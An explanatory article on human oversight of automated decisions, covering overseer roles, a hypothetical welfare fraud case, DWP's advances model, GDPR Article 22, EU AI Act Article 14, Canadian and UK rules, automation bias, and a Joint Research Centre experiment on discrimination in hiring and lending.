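# Human Oversight of Robots and Automated Decisions: Who Does It, and Who Checks the Overseers

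## What does it mean to oversee an automated decision, and who does it?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person or situation, or to recommend one to a human who decides. Welfare agencies use it to screen claims, banks to grade loan applications, and employers to rank applicants. The software may be a machine-learning model or a short list of fixed rules. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection regulator for EU institutions, covers both kinds of software. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, applies the term to British welfare decisions whether or not a human takes part.

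Human oversight is the work of the people who monitor an automated system and can correct, override or stop it. Some approve cases one at a time, while others watch from a control room as warehouse robots or driverless cars operate on their own. Companies and officials cite this work as reassurance, and legislators have begun to require it, notably in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. What the work involves depends a good deal on the person's place in the process.

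### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must act on each case before the decision takes effect. A human on the loop watches a running system and can step in, but the system does not wait for them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. A widely used scale of automation puts the two on neighbouring steps. On one, the computer acts if the human approves, and on the next, it acts unless the human vetoes in time. If the human falls asleep, a system with a human in the loop carries out no decisions, while a system with a human on the loop carries out all of them.

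People on the loop also differ in when they can step in. Someone may set limits on the system in advance and revise them as results come in, or read the logs every Friday and adjust the settings for next week. Only an operator who watches live can stop a particular decision before it affects someone.

Johann Laux distinguishes overseers by whether their judgment could have affected the initial decision. A first-degree overseer is someone whose judgment could have, such as a judge who reads a risk score before sentencing. A second-degree overseer, such as an auditor or an appeals board, reviews or corrects decisions afterwards. At Meta, a moderator who decides whether to remove a post is a first-degree overseer. The company's Oversight Board is a second-degree overseer because it hears appeals. In 2022 it restored a cartoon that a partly automated system had removed.

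The two vocabularies classify some people differently. Under Laux's earlier test, a clerk whose approval is required in every case is a first-degree overseer, because the clerk could refuse. Baum and Laux are stricter. They count that clerk as a working part of the process, and as an overseer only if someone has also prepared and placed the clerk to watch the system and intervene against its risks. One person can hold both roles, but is then checking a process they also run.

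### One fraud flag, from caseworker to court

In a hypothetical case, a cleaner named Joan has lost most of her shifts and applies for income support. The welfare agency's software gives each new claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, pays claims below 80 automatically and holds the rest. Joan scores 87, mostly because her bank account number also appears on another live claim. Fraud rings do reuse accounts, but the other claim is from Joan's brother, who shares her account and lost his job the same month.

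The caseworker sees Joan's form, the score and a one-line reason, "account in use on another claim". She can phone Joan, ask for a bank statement, release the money or refuse the claim. She is a first-degree overseer, and she is in the loop because nothing goes out until she acts.

Her supervisor sees the team's queue, the number of files each person has closed, and any case a caseworker brings over. If the caseworker asks about Joan before deciding, the supervisor can still change the outcome, which is first-degree oversight. If the supervisor reads Joan's file a week later in a sample of closed files, they can only reopen the case, which is second-degree oversight. The degree depends on when the supervisor intervenes rather than on their job title. The supervisor also sets the daily quota, and a quota of sixty files can change many decisions without anyone overruling a caseworker.

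The agency's AI officer works from a dashboard and never opens Joan's file. The dashboard shows the share of claims that the software holds, by age, region and type of household, and how often caseworkers release them. It might show that the software keeps holding claims from relatives who share an account and that caseworkers keep releasing them. The officer can raise the threshold to 90, have the developers remove the account rule, or switch the software off. Any of these would come too late for Joan's first decision but could still affect the next claimant's. The officer's role also makes Laux's distinction harder to apply, because whoever sets a threshold influences every decision made under it. Laux would decide case by case whether a system's developers count as overseers.

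The internal auditor works for the agency but outside the benefits team, and checks a sample of decision logs to see, for example, whether the caseworker opened the bank statement before refusing and how long she spent on the case. The auditor can report to the head of the agency but cannot pay Joan. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% of all logs as an example sampling rate and recommends sampling both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

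An outside auditor sees what the agency hands over, plus whatever the law or the contract lets the auditor demand, and can publish a finding that the system does not work as the agency claims. The regulator sees complaints, perhaps including Joan's, and can compel documents and order the agency to change or stop the processing. The court comes last, and only if Joan sues. It sees only what she and the agency put before it, but it can set aside the refusal, and a ruling that the scoring method is unlawful would apply to everyone else the software has flagged.

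Apart from the court, no one can both see much of the system and change Joan's decision. No caseworker sees the claims that score below 80, including any that are fraudulent.

A similar system is in use in Britain, where the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to screen requests for advances on Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. Staff review the requests that the model rates as high risk. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. DWP gives its reviewers less information than Joan's caseworker has. It mixes control cases in with the high-risk ones, shows no risk score, and does not tell staff that a model made the referral.

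Withholding the score from reviewers is a sensible guard against deference, since they cannot defer to a score they have not seen. But a reviewer who does not know that a model is involved can protect one claimant but cannot monitor the model. Although DWP calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard", such a reviewer is a gate and not an overseer of the software by Baum and Laux's definition.

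The department's analysts monitor the model. Their July 2025 fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found a pattern that no single reviewer could have noticed. The model referred people in some age groups more often than 35-to-44-year-olds, but a smaller share of those referrals were correct. DWP decided to retrain the model. One weakness of the assessment is that DWP counts a referral as correct when a human reviewer refuses payment, so the reviewers who check the model's referrals also determine its measured accuracy. If they refused every flagged request without looking, every referral would count as correct.

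Outsiders have had a harder time examining the model. UKAuthority reported that the National Audit Office, which audits government departments, brought up the model in its report on DWP's accounts. DWP withholds the model's architecture and the details of its training data under the Freedom of Information Act. It also went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's report *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, which draws on internal fairness analyses.

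### What an overseer needs

Three terms describe how a caseworker like Joan's can go wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. The caseworker might see "87" and stop looking for an innocent explanation. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. A caseworker who has seen too many bad flags might release everything, including the real fraud ring. Rubber-stamping is the act of approving the output without examining it. Automation bias can cause it, but so can a quota or fear of the boss. Some scholars use the term "quasi-automation" when a human formally decides but in practice follows the software. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it ran on its own.

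Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues give the most influential account in this literature of when oversight is effective, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this if and only if four conditions hold. Some summaries count three because they treat self-control as part of power. Joan's claim can fail on any of the four.

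- **Causal power.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Suppose the caseworker believes Joan, but releasing a held payment takes a code that her manager never gives out. She has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Something close to this happened in Poland between 2014 and 2019, when job-centre advisers had formal authority to override a profiling algorithm and, in the EDPS's account, some local managers discouraged or forbade it.
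- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. If the screen shows "87" and no reason, the caseworker has no cause to ask about the brother. Perfect knowledge is not necessary, only enough for the task.
- **Self-control.** The person can choose any of the available actions and carry it through. At the end of a double shift, on her hundred-and-fortieth file, the caseworker has the button and the bank statement and still does not take them in.
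- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected. If the agency pays a bonus for refusals, a rested and well-informed caseworker may refuse Joan anyway. The EDPS reads Australia's Robodebt scheme of 2016–2019 this way. Staff who were supposed to review automated debt notices could in theory have overridden them, but management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

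The remedies can interfere with one another. Requiring overseers to explain their decisions should make them more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues point out that a caseworker who must file a report for every override, but for no other decision, may stop overriding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the conditions to the design of the job, on the view that stimulating work with some autonomy helps people stay attentive and that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

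Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together are what make a person morally responsible, which gives them a slogan: effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The moral point cuts against a common practice. An agency that denies its caseworker the release code, or the reason for the flag, cannot fairly blame her for Joan's refusal. (They caution against reading legal liability off this.)

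These conditions are conceptual, and nobody can use them as they stand to measure an agency. How much power or knowledge is "sufficient" varies with the setting, and the paper leaves open how much effectiveness is enough. The conditions also apply to one person, whereas seven people handle Joan's case.

### Oversight as the work of several people

In the summer of 2025, computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers spent a week discussing human oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre. Their report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), keeps the four conditions and treats oversight as the last layer of protection, which depends on all the other layers and is often shared among several people. Training, good screens and reasonable hours make oversight possible, but the working group on definitions declined to count them as oversight.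 By that definition, an agency that answers criticism by pointing to its training course has not shown that it has oversight.

The seminar also produced a framework, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full. It separates the task layer, where software and staff process claims, from the oversight layer, where people watch the task layer and intervene in it. The oversight layer has at least three parts. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs, systemic overseers look at patterns and can retrain or redesign the system, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. All of them repeat the same cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening.

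For monitoring to work, the relevant signs must be available, and the overseer must notice them and read them correctly. Intervention requires a person who is able and willing to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. These conditions are more specific than "epistemic access" and "causal power". In Joan's case, they distinguish an agency that never recorded the brother's name from one that put it on a screen nobody opens, two problems that would need quite different fixes.

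A worked example on hiring shows how the parts depend on each other. Software transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit, but it does worse with poor audio and with people whose first language is not English. The hiring manager sees the transcription error rate for one applicant and can ignore that applicant's score. A technician sees when scores diverge between groups and can stop the software. A compliance officer judges whether the divergence is unfair and can also stop the software. If the manager never reports the odd cases, the technician may not know where to look. Gaube and colleagues filled in the framework's template for this example and found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

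The co-authors filled in the template themselves for four fields in all, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. Their exercise shows that the template helps people spot gaps on paper, but showing that agencies make fewer mistakes when they use it would require data on outcomes.

### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that "human in the loop" now works much as green labels do in greenwashing, by presenting a product favourably and omitting uncomfortable facts. They also object to the metaphor. Early remote-controlled machines had a real loop, in which sensors sent signals in and commands went back out to motors, with a human somewhere on the circuit. A welfare decision has no such loop. They suggest asking what effect any claimed human in the loop has on decisions, and what evidence there is for that effect.

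The charge seems right about the slogan but slightly overstated about the loop. DWP trains its model on the outcomes of past advances, so decisions do slowly feed back into the software. This carries its own risk, because a careless refusal this year could become a training example the next. Baum and Laux also show that "in" and "on" can be given a definite causal meaning. The demand for evidence is harder to answer. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the department defended the model by saying that real people "always make the final call". But DWP's main performance figure is that the model finds fraud risk about three times as well as random selection, which doesn't measure how often the people making the final call get it right.

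That gap raises two questions, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether overseers can do the job, for example whether a caseworker with reasonable time and a working override button notices a wrong flag. Psychologists can test this. The second is who makes sure that overseers do the job, which depends on who sets the quotas, reads the logs and pays the auditor, and on what happens to a caseworker who rejects too many flags. Laux divides the difficulties of oversight into lack of competence and bad incentives, and finds both among second-degree overseers too. An auditor, for example, may not understand the software, or may be lenient to win next year's contract. Laux proposes six principles for building distrust of overseers into institutions.

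## What do laws require of human overseers?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 official documents on how people should oversee government algorithms and sorts them by the kind of oversight they call for. The documents include passed and proposed laws, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on two controversial American uses of risk scores. The survey covers only human judgment at the moment an algorithm gives its output, which roughly matches first-degree oversight, so it leaves out rules on auditors and appeals boards.

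Twenty of the documents, all passed or proposed laws, restrict decisions that software makes alone. Many follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Twelve explicitly let people who receive such a decision ask a human to review it.

Fourteen documents rely on discretion, which means software may advise as long as a person is free to depart from the advice. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, for example, the state's Supreme Court accepted the use of COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts rearrest, because sentencing judges could decide how much weight to give it. Vendors make the same argument. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, advised staff to override the score when their professional judgment differed.

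The other seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement, because a person can be present without contributing anything. A Washington State law requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that use facial recognition. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three recurring elements: the reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on its output.

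The counts are weak evidence of how common each approach is worldwide, because ten of the fourteen discretion documents concern the two American uses, which Green deliberately searched for. The three categories are still a good guide to the main rules, and the GDPR shows the problem with the oldest category.

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

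Article 22 restricts only decisions that are "solely" automated. At Joan's benefits agency, these include the low-scoring claims that the software pays by itself, although few claimants would complain about those. Joan's own claim goes to a caseworker. On a literal reading, Article 22 does not cover a refusal if the caseworker clicks "refuse", even two seconds after opening the file. Green points out that this gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer, because doing so removes the legal protections. The restriction also never applied to many of the most disputed systems, such as sentencing scores, where a human already made the final decision.

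Regulators have tried to close this gap through guidance. The Article 29 Working Party, the former joint body of EU data protection authorities, said that oversight must be more than a token gesture. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office said that a decision stays within Article 22 if a human merely rubber-stamped it. However, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a given decision.

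The right to ask for human review after a decision is also weaker than it sounds. Green notes that people must seek the review themselves after they have been harmed, and many don't know about the right or can't afford to pursue it. If Joan waits two months for her review, she still goes without the money during that time.

The EU Court of Justice went further than the guidance in December 2023, when it held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. If the Court had agreed, Article 22 might have applied to neither company, because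 SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank could have said that an employee made it.

Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as applying even when the bank's employee has both formal and real power to decide otherwise. The deciding factor is how far the final decision depended on the score, which is partly an empirical question. A bank whose loan officers almost never depart from a low score will find it hard to argue that they decide independently. However, the Court set no percentage. The case also concerned a score passed from one company to another, so it is less certain how the judgment applies inside a single agency like Joan's.

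### Abilities, staff and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assumes that a person will oversee a high-risk system and specifies what that person must be able to do. High-risk systems include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses creditworthiness. The duties fall partly on the provider, who develops the system, and partly on the deployer, who uses it. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the European Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk.

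Article 14 tells providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4), the system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
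- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The list covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. It leaves out fitting intentions, so a caseworker who earns a bonus for refusals could still meet every requirement on it.

Article 14(5) adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, and police and border forces are among the most likely users of the technology. Separate verification is the closest Article 14 comes to requiring independence,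 but the reviewers need not be independent of their employer, and both may be relying on the same blurry photograph.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if serious risks appear. The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that nothing clearly obliges the deployer to put the specified measures in place. This seems right for elaborate arrangements that the instructions only recommend, but less convincing where the instructions plainly require a trained reviewer to approve each score, since ignoring that requirement would breach the deployer's duty to follow them.

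Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that Article 14(4) suits AI agents, systems that carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision. A stop button helps only if someone can recognise in time that the agent should stop. Reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may no longer exist once the agent has sent money or deleted a file.

Compliance with Article 14 is also hard to verify because the article describes a capability, while a regulator mostly sees paperwork. Bauer (2026) writes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that an inspector can observe that a company appointed and trained someone, but not that this person would overturn a wrong output. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the point does not depend on his authority. It applies equally to the deployer's duty to find "competent" staff.

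### Dates, standards and guidance

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit and law enforcement. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, but the new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards aren't ready. The content of the core requirements has not changed, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

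The treatment of older systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities get no such permanent exemption, but a private employer that buys CV-ranking software in 2026 and leaves its design unchanged might never have to assign the human overseer that Article 26 requires. That is an odd incentive, since older software doesn't obviously need less oversight.

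The technical standard on oversight is still a draft. Its wording will matter a great deal, because companies that follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, can presume that they meet the corresponding legal requirement. Germany's standards body, DIN, opened the draft to public comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft covers all sectors and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. In most cases these are providers, rather than organisations such as a benefits office that wants to know how many files a reviewer can sensibly handle in a day.

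Gardhouse and colleagues note that industry supplies most of the members of the committee that writes these standards, and that civil society groups often lack the resources to take part. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, shows that the process has drawn official criticism for its lack of openness.

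Commission guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk but leave the duties of providers and deployers to separate, forthcoming guidelines. The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the classification guidance as a draft in mid-November.

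The draft says that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). An employer therefore could not escape the Act by having a manager sign off the software's shortlist. The GDPR encourages that tactic because its rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

Article 6(3) also lets a provider treat a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if its own assessment finds that the system poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can turn a tool that is only "meant" to support people into one that effectively decides. No authority reviews the provider's assessment before the system goes on sale, and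 if the system isn't high-risk, the duty to make its users aware of automation bias does not apply.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal agencies and sets stricter requirements for systems whose decisions have more serious effects. Before using a system, an agency completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which rates the system's effects on a four-level scale from minor and easily reversible to very serious and irreversible. At levels I and II, software may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and "the final decision must be made by a human", in the 2021 wording that Green quotes.

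The directive also requires peer review from level II upwards. Before the system goes live, the agency must have it examined by qualified people, for example from a university, another public body or a specialist contractor. Staff training also becomes more demanding at the higher levels. Article 22 of the GDPR does not require this early outside review, which is a strength of the Canadian approach. But peer reviewers examine the software, and a favourable review does not show that a caseworker will notice its errors. The agency also fills in its own questionnaire. If Joan's agency rated her fraud score at level II, no human would have to see her claim.

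Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22 in UK law so that a decision counts as solely automated if it involved no *meaningful* human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. A token reviewer therefore no longer satisfies the wording of the law. But the Act also permits most of the significant automated decisions that the old rule restricted. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain where a decision relies on especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

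So the statute sets a stricter standard for human involvement but requires it in fewer cases. It also allows a minister to specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. That could make the standard usefully precise, although the minister would belong to the same government as DWP and other departments that run these systems.

The table compares what each rule expressly asks for.

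| Rule | Competence | Authority | Time | Independence | Test that oversight works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In guidance only | In guidance only | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Only if "support" includes it | Two separate checks of biometric matches | No required trial with the deployer's own staff |
| Canada's directive | Training at higher levels | Human makes the final decision at levels III and IV | No | Partly, through outside peer reviewers | Peer review of the system, not of its overseers |
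| UK Act of 2025 | Not spelled out | Implied by "meaningful" | No | No | No |

The missing entries under "time" are surprising, since time is easier to specify than competence. No single number would suit every job. In an example from the EDPS, a person checks a photograph that software has labelled as a person driving. Confirming that the picture shows a driver takes a moment, but judging whether the driver is committing an offence takes longer. A law could still require deployers to work out how long a proper review takes and have enough staff to do it, but none of the four expressly does. Rules for particular sectors, including vehicles and weapons, and American rules for public agencies add further duties.

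### Judges as overseers

Judges are a useful test of how much overseers can achieve when they have authority and independence. A judge can reject a risk score without asking a manager for a release code, and nobody may lawfully set the judge a quota of rejections. The AI Act lists some systems for the administration of justice as high-risk, so courts that use them will have to assign someone to oversee them. The judge who reads the output is an obvious candidate.

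*Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026) concludes that oversight is too big a task for judges alone. It examines judges' skills, motivations, biases and professional responsibilities, and proposes a different way of involving them. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) similarly argues for dedicated oversight bodies, partly because judges may lack full control over the systems they use.

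Judges, like DWP's reviewers, see one case at a time, which is a reason to have both articles. A judge who is careful in every hearing could still pass on a small bias against young defendants for years. Someone also has to compare cases across courtrooms, which is a separate job and probably needs a statistician.

### Can a law make someone aware of bias?

Article 14(4)(b) addresses automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers chose this one. A provider that breaches Article 14 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

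Awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, which courts can establish, as they do with intent in criminal trials. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider must do more than warn of the bias, because Article 14 requires oversight to be *effective*, and a warning that changes nothing fails that standard. They therefore reject a defense that a provider could raise, that its duty ends with "enabling" awareness and a paragraph in the manual does so. In their view, the occurrence of automation bias could itself be evidence that the provider failed in its duty.

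Someone would then have to prove that the bias occurred. Suppose Joan's caseworker refused her because the screen showed 87. One wrong refusal doesn't establish bias, since the caseworker might have weighed the evidence and made an honest mistake. Psychologists usually detect automation bias by running experiments over many decisions, and recreating an agency's working conditions afterwards would be slow and expensive. A standardised test might help one day, but psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test for unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could study the instructions given to staff and check time stamps for signs of inattention.

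An expert also needs to know what the unbiased decision would have been, and often nobody does. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss hiring software whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 30% and the men's 40%, a ratio of 75%, so the shortlist fails the provider's own test. An overseer might still approve it as fair, because with so few applicants, one more woman would have brought the ratio to 100%, and because EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the overseer deferred to the machine or used the discretion the law requires.

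Article 14(4)(b) also places the duty only on the provider, which controls just some of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer sets the workload, training and working hours, which contribute to the bias as well. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should impose a matching duty on deployers, because staff can hardly have the "necessary competence" if they do not know about a danger that the Act singles out. This reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

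Even if the law holds the right party responsible, awareness of automation bias may be the wrong goal. Halving a caseworker's queue could reduce the bias without teaching her anything about it. Repeated warnings could cause algorithm aversion and lead her to reject sound advice. A provider worried about fines might prefer that outcome, since the Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance.

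Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer the technical standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, covering all the relevant biases. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the findings. Laux and Ruschemeier argue against writing a precise list of measures into the law because the causes of automation bias vary between workplaces and the research is still developing. A fixed list would miss things that matter in a particular setting, and it could include measures that are easy to enforce but might do nothing, such as a compulsory pop-up warning.

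But this flexibility leaves much of the choice to the organisations that pay for the measures. Laux and Ruschemeier concede that industry may capture the standards process. Green accepts that a legal standard can depend on context, but adds that at least some of what it requires must improve outcomes. His proposal is stricter than any of the four rules. A government agency would have to publish evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and win public approval, before using the algorithm.

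Such evidence can be expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive trials of whether oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that European lawmakers will demand a trial for every high-risk system, and for many systems that would be excessive. But a law can require an agency to measure its results without prescribing its methods. For example, it could let Joan's agency organise its reviews however it likes, but require it to occasionally add known errors to the queue and report how many its caseworkers catch.

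## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The number of errors its caseworkers catch is only half of what Joan's agency would need to know, because reviewers also overrule outputs that were right. Suppose that a share *p* of the software's outputs is wrong. A reviewer catches a share *h* of the wrong ones and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the right ones. Review then reduces the number of errors only when

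*hp* > *f*(1 − *p*).

Suppose there are 10,000 decisions, with *p* = 5%, *h* = 40% and *f* = 3%. The software gets 500 wrong and 9,500 right. The reviewer fixes 200 of the 500 but spoils 285 of the 9,500, so the total rises from 500 errors to 585. She still doesn't look bad, because she leaves 97% of the correct outputs alone, and an agency that recorded only her catches would see the 200 corrections but not the 285 new errors.

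The condition is equivalent to *h*/*f* > (1 − *p*)/*p*. The right-hand side is how many times more likely the reviewer must be to override a wrong output than a right one, and it rises steeply as the software improves.

| Share of outputs that are wrong (*p*) | *h*/*f* must exceed | If *h* = 40%, *f* must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40% |
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

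The formula assumes that overriding a wrong output always produces the right answer, which is true for yes-or-no decisions but not for decisions such as the size of a benefit. It also counts all errors equally, but an agency that considers refusing an honest claimant much worse than paying a dishonest one could reasonably accept some extra payments to fraudsters. Finally, *p* has to describe the cases the reviewer sees. Joan's caseworker sees only claims that score 80 or more. If 60% of those come from honest people, even a caseworker who decided each file by tossing a coin would overturn more wrong flags than correct ones.

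The EDPS calls oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", and the inequality is the simplest version of that test. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI agents that rate teaching videos, supplies measured values for both sides of it. Experts checked the agents' outputs, among which the researchers had planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct outputs. About a quarter of their ratings concerned planted errors, and at that rate checking pays off. At *p* = 5%, the same experts would fix 220 errors in 10,000 and create 950. They would break even when about 19% of the outputs were wrong. (Disagreeing on a form is not quite overriding. The experts often recognised a bad output without changing their own rating.)

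### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human overseers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025).

The applicants were real people, so the researchers could compare each choice with the applicants' actual results. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in the two countries did as many sums of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a trust game, in which each received a loan of 100 points that grew to 300 and chose how much to send back. The average applicant solved 61 sums and returned 108 points. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview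 score. It favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants. HR staff chose whom to hire for an arithmetic task, and bank staff chose whom to lend to. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from the fair model, and 477 saw recommendations from the generic model. The software graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. Participants didn't have to follow the recommendations, and their instructions stated that relying on the generic model could lead to discrimination. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

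Participants followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one, but didn't follow either very often. Even when the software rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

The professionals lost money by ignoring the software. Bank staff who had the generic model got back 109.8 points per loan, compared with 109.1 for those who decided alone, and would have got 119.8 by always following it. HR staff who had either model hired people who solved 59.9 sums on average, compared with 59.1 for staff without one. Always following the generic model would have raised the average to 64.8, and always following the fair one would have raised it to 61.2. The professionals who decided alone showed no statistically significant improvement over random choice. But the researchers had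 no separate data for testing their models, so the figures for always following the models may be too high.

The software changed who got chosen. Without it, the professionals slightly preferred women. Other things equal, a woman paired with a man had about a 54% chance of selection. Participants were also 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but German participants still favoured Germans over Italians. The generic model shifted choices towards men and against Italians. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), describes the shift towards men as a reversal, from discrimination against men to discrimination against women. The longer report describes a reduced bias against men overall, with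 a reversal among male participants. The two accounts therefore differ on whether the overall shift went past equality.

The conference paper concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That conclusion fits the 55% figure but gives too little weight to the other finding, which is that these professionals still picked up some of the prejudice while ignoring most of the useful advice.

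Participants also had little awareness of how they used the software. Those who said they had relied on it were no more likely to have followed it than those who said they had not. Those who worked with the generic model rated it as fair as the others rated theirs, even though the instructions described the difference. A staff survey therefore seems a poor way to find out whether oversight works.

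Thirteen participants later gave interviews. They generally saw their job as representing their employer, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Some accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," said one German finance professional. Most did not know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, but they illustrate why Sterz and colleagues made fitting intentions a separate condition, since a loan officer may notice bias and have the power to correct it but think that is someone else's job.

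### Judges, police and child-welfare screeners

Using six characteristics to guess how well a stranger does arithmetic is very different from hiring. Real decision-makers often know things that the software doesn't, so their overrides could be better than the ones in the experiment.

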